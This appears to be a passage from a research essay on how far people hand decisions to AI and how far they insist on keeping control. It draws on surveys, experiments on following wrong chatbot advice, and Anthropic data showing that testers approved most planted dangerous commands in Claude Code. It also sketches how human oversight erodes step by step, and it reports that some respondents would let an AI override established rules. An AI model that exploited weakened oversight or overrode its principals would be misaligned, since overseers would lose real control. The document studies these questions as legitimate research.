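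Two years later, Spain's IE University asked a more specific question in *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). It asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests".

| Country | Strongly in favour | In favour overall | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15% | 75% | 25% |
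| Spain | 34% | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Estonia | 10% | 56% | 44% |
| Poland | 20% | 55% | 45% |
| France | 18% | 52% | 48% |
| Sweden | 10% | 47% | 53% |
| Germany | 15% | 46% | 54% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 44% | 56% |
| United States | 8% | 40% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 31% | 69% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with either a universal taboo or a simple contrast between East and West. The gap between Spain and the United Kingdom is 35 points, the same as the gap between China and the United States. Chinese support was also mostly mild. The share strongly in favour in China was about the same as the European average of 16%, and less than half the share in Spain.

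Many people who favoured giving AI seats in parliament were probably expressing their view of politicians. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, told CNBC that belief in democracy had been declining for decades and that people blamed politicians. The rest of the survey supports him. The researchers told respondents that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked who should decide on their own mortgage. Only 25% of Europeans chose the AI, half the share who would give it seats in parliament. In China, 49% chose it for the mortgage, while 75% would give it seats. People who trusted AI to govern should also be willing to let it approve a loan. Distrust of politicians can't fully explain the results, though, since Americans, like Europeans, said that ending corruption would do most to restore their belief in democracy, and most Americans still opposed giving AI seats.

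The proposal was also milder than the headlines suggested, since it would leave some human members in parliament, who could presumably outvote the algorithm, and it assumed that the algorithm would serve the voter's interests. In studies that vary how much power AI gets, support depends on the amount. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. In a German experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, people thought it more legitimate for AI to support officials than to replace them, and saw fully automatic decisions as illegitimate. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, also found that Germans were sceptical overall about AI in politics.

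Voters have rarely had the chance to choose government by AI. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, a candidate for mayor promised to let AI run the city. Support shrank in later elections, and in 2022 the "AI mayor" got 516 votes. Fringe candidates lose for many reasons, but this one lost in Japan, where people are supposedly more comfortable with machines than anywhere else.

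### What people refuse everywhere

The widest survey on AI and political authority comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs regular online discussions with people around the world. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

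In the same round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. Even if everyone who wanted AI to decide was in this group, about nine in ten of the group did not choose it. Only 8.4% of respondents wanted a human to decide for them. People therefore seem to object to anyone else deciding, which is a demand for self-government more than a prejudice against machines.

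Participants were also asked about an AI that decides more accurately than people. 65.8% still said it should never set the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. This is the most direct evidence yet that many people reject machine authority absolutely, because the AI's greater accuracy was a premise of the question. One popular reason, which at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with, was that humans have to live with the decision and the AI does not. Pope Leo makes a similar argument about judges and soldiers.

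The main weakness is the sample, which was recruited through an online research platform, was two-thirds under 35, and is not presented as representative of any single country. It is also easy to say "never" in a survey, as the students who refused to trade away forests showed, and about a third of participants did not say it. In Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a summary of earlier rounds, 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. The same summary gives 58% as the share who thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That figure is best ignored, because Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives.

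Europeans were more united in rejecting an AI boss. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 people in ten countries whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI. Overall, 90% chose the human and 10% chose the AI. At least 84% chose the human in every country, including Spain and Italy, the two European countries most in favour of algorithms in parliament. People deal with a boss every day, so they may want sympathy from one as much as they want control.

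The demand for control varies in strength and probably in kind. Chinese participants cared somewhat less about controlling AI than Americans did and were much happier for it to act on its own, and the share of people who would give an algorithm a seat in parliament is more than twice as high in China as in Britain. The wish to keep the last word seems to vary much less. This is a narrower demand than keeping machines out of government, since a country could meet it while letting AI do most of the governing. The evidence for this wish is thinnest in China, where it matters most because people there were the most open to algorithms in parliament. Only Europeans were asked the question about bosses, and there is no reliable figure for any single country on the question about a more accurate AI setting the rules.

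## How readily people hand over decisions, and what they pay to keep them

People in many countries tell researchers that they want the final say over machines, yet they hand decisions to machines every day. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Of these, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. But fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for medical treatment. For each of these decisions, about half (45% to 54%) wanted no AI involved.

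These answers are compatible, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can still cook something else, whereas a prisoner can't decline a parole decision. Many people also accepted a limited role for AI, with 34% willing to let it assist with hiring and 26% with parole, as long as it didn't make the final decision. Not all of the use is voluntary, since 31% of employed adults said their job required it. The sample came from an online panel with quotas, not a random draw, so it may overstate how many people use AI.

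*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a smaller survey, asked 289 US adults which parts of a task they would give up, across 45 scenarios from everyday life and work. Participants distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out and who should have authority over it. In their own words, many described the AI doing a large part of the work while a person oversees it, approves it or makes the final decision. They wanted more automation when they expected to save money and less when they feared losing personal fulfilment.

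Both surveys record what people say they would accept. Companies that run AI systems can also see how much supervision people actually give up.

### Letting an agent act without approval

An AI agent carries out a task step by step on its own, rather than only answering questions. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. Until August 2026, users had to approve each of its actions unless they chose to turn this check off.

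Many people handed over decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer users of an AI agent with people who had used it hundreds of times. A "turn" is the agent's work from when it starts to when it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts with no manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

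Experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are keen users who may have trusted the agent more from the start. Most interruptions weren't attempts to take the work back. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%). In about 14% of cases, they stopped the agent because they had enough help to go on alone or wanted to do the next step themselves.

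People supervised AI agents less closely on harder tasks. Among actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. But only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so most mistakes could in principle be undone. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the company can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later.

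People who kept the approval step often failed to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A high rate is expected, since most requests were probably safe. To test whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

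The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. Anthropic also sells the product and published these figures to justify a change it had decided to make. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, so a person approving a sixtieth request has the power to stop the AI but is barely using it.

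Users were far more attentive to larger questions. They rejected the agent's plans for whole tasks 39% of the time. They seem to have cared about the overall plan but lost interest in the individual steps.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic reversed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Software now checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky, and users who want to approve every step must turn that option on. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. People had already handed over much of the work, and by default they now hand over much of the checking too.

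Anthropic has handed more of its own work to AI than most organisations have. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on the company's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. Staff were already supervising less closely in 2025. Between August and December, the average number of times they stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An AI company is not typical, but its engineers understand the technology's faults better than almost anyone, so ignorance can't explain why they delegate so much.

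### Accepting wrong answers

A person can have the final say on a decision and still let an AI determine it. In *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without thinking it through. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

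In the main experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, without telling the participants. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

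| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Using the chatbot was optional. Including the puzzles on which they ignored it, people adopted its wrong answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). People who had the chatbot were more confident than those who worked alone (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in the blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

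Expertise helps a little when an AI's suggestion is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public saw an AI's suggested answer when making decisions about tutoring. When the suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Both groups did significantly worse than people who saw no suggestion.

Access to a chatbot made people less willing to decline a question, even when a wrong answer lost them money. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in all, and some of the experiments put money at stake. The questions, which the chatbot almost always got wrong, were about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they gained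 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They declined 41% of the time when they had no chatbot, but only 8% of the time when they could ask one.

In the same experiment, people relied less on advice when they could lose money. They asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and they got 16% right rather than 11%. People working alone got about 27% right. The chatbot's advice also affected people who hadn't asked for it. When its answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% when they saw no answer.

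Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak chatbot and questions it would get wrong. Stronger models answered many of the questions correctly, and following advice is usually sensible, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often people go wrong in ordinary life. But they show that the right to overrule a machine protects people less than it seems to, because many people will not notice when they need to use it.

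### Letting a chatbot settle personal decisions

Letting a chatbot decide whether you leave your partner or what you say to your sister is more serious than accepting its wrong answer about a film. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this more serious reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI model to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or let it make decisions and take actions that express their values.

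Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or society, and less than 1% of those on software. The 8% includes conversations in which the chatbot merely encouraged a doubtful belief, so it does not measure the share of people who let a chatbot make their relationship decisions.

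In extreme cases, users asked the chatbot for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, copied them and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges. Others called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. A few later regretted sending a message the chatbot had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, consider this a minimum, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

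Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what people want in the long run, but they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* describes apps, such as Moot, that make money from people's wish to have someone else decide.

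### Putting a price on control

Economists have measured how much people will pay to keep a decision. But people may keep a decision because they expect to earn more by making it themselves, not because they value control. To separate these motives, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found the point at which each participant was indifferent between making a decision and handing it to someone else. They then measured how much each of the two resulting gambles was worth to that participant when no decision came with it. If the gamble that had come with the decision was worth less, the difference was what the participant had been willing to pay to decide. Most participants were willing to pay something.

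In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a simpler method. Participants could win money by betting either that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They had already estimated the chance of each, so the researchers knew which bet each person thought was better.

The earlier working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) gives the details needed for an example. The prize was $20, so betting on oneself has an expected cost of 20 × (the partner's chance − one's own chance) dollars. Suppose that one participant makes these choices:

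| Her estimate of her own chance | Her estimate of her partner's chance | Value of betting on herself | Value of betting on her partner | Cost of keeping control | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $12 | $12 | $0 | Herself |
| 55% | 60% | $11 | $12 | $1 | Herself |
| 50% | 60% | $10 | $12 | $2 | Her partner |

Someone who will give up $1, but not $2, to bet on herself rather than her partner values control at between $1 and $2. If she placed infinite value on control, she would bet on herself even with a 5% chance of winning against her partner's 95%, and give up $18 in expected winnings.

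Over 80% of the real participants consistently kept control up to some cost and gave it up beyond that. The most common limit was zero, meaning these people took the better bet. More than a quarter would pay something to keep control, and some would pay to avoid depending on themselves. Very high limits were rare. The average limit was between $0.62 and $1.19, or 8% to 15% of what people expected to earn. In the published results, people bet on themselves in 64.9% of their decisions, but their own estimates implied they should have done so in 56.4%.

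How much people paid for control also depended on how clearly they saw the cost. In one version of the experiment, 22 participants chose between the questions without first estimating any chances, and they bet on themselves significantly more often. People willing to pay for control may be embarrassed to do so when they can see from the numbers on the screen that it is a bad deal.

A finite price is good evidence that people do not treat this kind of control as absolute. But the stakes were small, and the control at issue was only the chance to rely on one's own answer. Someone who would sell that for a dollar might still never sell their vote. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) supports this caution. Its experiments found that people in France and Japan valued control for its own sake, and tested whether this came from a desire for power, for independence from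 others, or for self-reliance. Only self-reliance was significant. A wish not to live under someone else's authority is much closer to the desire for independence, which the experiments did not detect. *Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, found that people also differ in whether they want to choose at all, with a majority valuing choice for its own sake and a substantial minority disliking it.

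Newer experiments have replaced the human partner with a machine. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) tested whether participants would delegate hiring decisions and forecasts to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little, even after learning that both the AI and the other person performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. This fits the international survey in which few people wanted an AI to decide for their community and not many more wanted another human to. At least for decisions like these, much apparent distrust of machines seems to be a wish to decide for oneself.

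In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with three kinds of AI help. An "advisor" proposed trades that the player could reject, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "delegate" traded by itself. All three used the same model, which was better at the game than people. More players favoured the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), but groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. With the other two, players altered or ignored good proposals. They seem to have given up money to keep control, although they may not have realised it. Part of that money would have gone to the other players, and the evidence that delegating increased the individual's own earnings was only suggestive.

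Other results suggest that how much people will sacrifice to keep control depends on what they would be giving up. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 participants weighed control against better results differently for decisions about money than for decisions about romance. Estache (2025) describes an experiment in which people preferred to be paid for their own answer to a task than for their partner's. The preference disappeared when the alternative was a lottery that picked one of the two answers at random, so a 50% chance that their own answer would count was apparently enough for them. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people may not resist an arrangement that leaves them only a small part in the decision.

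### How small handovers add up

A hypothetical office that decides who gets disability benefits starts by letting an AI summarise the files. The summaries are good, so the AI begins to recommend decisions, which officers approve or reject. After a year, they agree with nearly all of its recommendations, and the manager lets them approve simple cases in batches. Later, officers look only at cases that people appeal. The staff who remember how to assess a claim from scratch retire, and the office doesn't replace them. At any point in this process, everyone in the office could sincerely have told a pollster that a machine should never decide who gets benefits.

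Each step in the story is small. The officers only have to stop doing one tedious thing, and nobody asks them to accept a machine's authority. People with protected values often accept small violations, and Claude Code users approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of plans. When people approve a plan one action at a time, they can overlook a value they would defend if they saw the whole plan.

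The steps also look reversible. The officers can reject any recommendation, and the manager can end batch approval tomorrow. But one task may be easy to take back even when all of them together are not. Suppose someone hands over 100 small tasks, each of which used to take ten minutes a week. Taking them all back would take nearly 17 hours a week, assuming the person still knows how to do them. At Anthropic, if the engineers gave up Claude and kept writing code at the rate they now write it themselves, the company would produce less than a tenth as much. They would have more time to write without Claude's code to review, but hardly enough to write ten times as much.

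Many of the steps toward handing over decisions happen by default, or because someone else decided. An officer who wants to assess every file by hand has to ask for an exception and explain why. Similarly, a Claude Code user who wants to approve each action now has to change a setting. When an answer appears on a screen whether or not anyone wanted it, the reader can only choose whether to ignore it.

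The comparison people make may matter most. At each step, the officer weighs the machine's help against working longer, not against human control, so the taboo on trading control away never comes into play. Settlers and refugees reacted angrily to an offer of money for something sacred because the offer made the exchange explicit, which a software update does not do. Competition can have the same effect on organisations, since a firm that insists on human judgement compares itself with rivals that work faster. Kulveit and others, whose argument Sharma and colleagues summarise, warned in 2025 that people could lose influence over the economy and culture in this way as AI displaces them from one role after another.

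The story is plausible, and there is evidence for its separate parts, but no study has followed an institution through the whole sequence. The sequence could also stop halfway if officers kept checking difficult cases indefinitely, or reverse if a scandal over wrongly refused benefits brought the human assessors back.

### Three explanations of the gap

People's actions may differ from their stated views because they say they want human control when it sounds right, but don't value it enough to give up a little convenience. That would fit the 97% approval rate, how little people gave up to keep control in the quiz experiments, and their following wrong advice when they could have taken a minute to think. But most of these decisions, such as whether to approve a line of code, are ones that few people ever said a human must make. People do want humans to decide matters such as parole, but individuals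 rarely have the chance to delegate those decisions, so their habits with chatbots can't show that they are insincere. Some people also act on their objections. In a grading task, opponents used AI 42% less.

Another explanation is that people delegate because they can take the decision back. On this view, using an agent all day gives up no more authority than employing an accountant. The most direct evidence comes from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 participants played firms setting prices. A third had no algorithm, a third could hand all their pricing to one for a whole game, and a third could adopt one and still override it in any round. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across games and was significantly higher when people could override the algorithm. The explanation also fits the experienced users who interrupted Claude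 Code more often.

Delegation is revocable, though, only if people would notice a reason to revoke it and could do the job themselves afterwards. The testers who approved a dangerous command had a working off switch in front of them. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students who got stuck while relying on AI tended to turn to more AI. One solved a problem by asking a different model, but was never able to work it out alone. People may also overrate their ability to supervise. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but they judged only 49% of factual statements about it correctly, about the same as everyone else.

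People may also sincerely hold the value and break it, as they do with promises to exercise. If so, we would expect regret, unease and support for rules that bind everyone, and there is some evidence of each. A few users regretted the messages they had let Claude write, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey were worried about AI, and 59% of all adults wanted strict regulation. Practicing Christians, who use AI more than other Americans and also worry about it, may be another example. But people can worry about AI for reasons unrelated to control, and there are very few recorded cases of regret.

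Most of the evidence best fits the view that people are willing to delegate as long as they can take control back, because they give up tasks much more readily than the final say. They use the final say badly once they have it, which a shallow commitment to control would explain. There is weaker evidence that many people really value control but act against that value, though researchers have hardly looked for it.

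The three explanations make different predictions, so better evidence could separate them.

| What researchers could do | If the value is shallow | If people rely on being able to take decisions back | If people are breaking a value they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer money to make a handover permanent | Most accept a small sum | Most refuse, or ask for far more than for a temporary one | Many refuse in advance but give in when the moment comes |
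| Show people everything they have handed over | Little changes | They check that they can still override it | They feel guilty and try to take some of it back |
| Let people vote on a rule that limits delegation for everyone | They oppose it if it is inconvenient | They support keeping an override but not a limit on use | They support the limit, even though it restricts them |

The offer of money would be the most informative, because it would measure how much people value being able to take decisions back, while the existing experiments price a single decision. If people asked for $1 to let an AI make their investments for a month and $1.20 to let it do so for life with no way out, they would place almost no value on that ability. If they asked for $100,000 for the lifetime arrangement instead, their daily delegation would be very little evidence of how firmly they hold on to control.

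Evidence on whether people take back decisions they have handed over is partial and mixed. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, adoption of the algorithm fell as participants gained experience, and many overrode its prices, mainly because they saw a chance to make more money. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes a lottery experiment in which most people delegated to an algorithm from the start and then stuck to their choice from round to round. People seem willing to take a decision back when they can see that they are losing out by delegating it. That willingness is a poor safeguard against a machine that performs well, because people would see no such loss.

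The change to Claude Code's default could provide a larger test. Users who had chosen their own setting kept it, and anyone can return to approving each action. The share who switch back, and who still approve each action months later, would show how much people value that check when keeping it takes a little effort. A harder test for institutions would be to run a benefits office or a software team without its AI for a month. The staff's control would be real if they could still do the work. Otherwise, they would have the right to take decisions back but little ability to use it.
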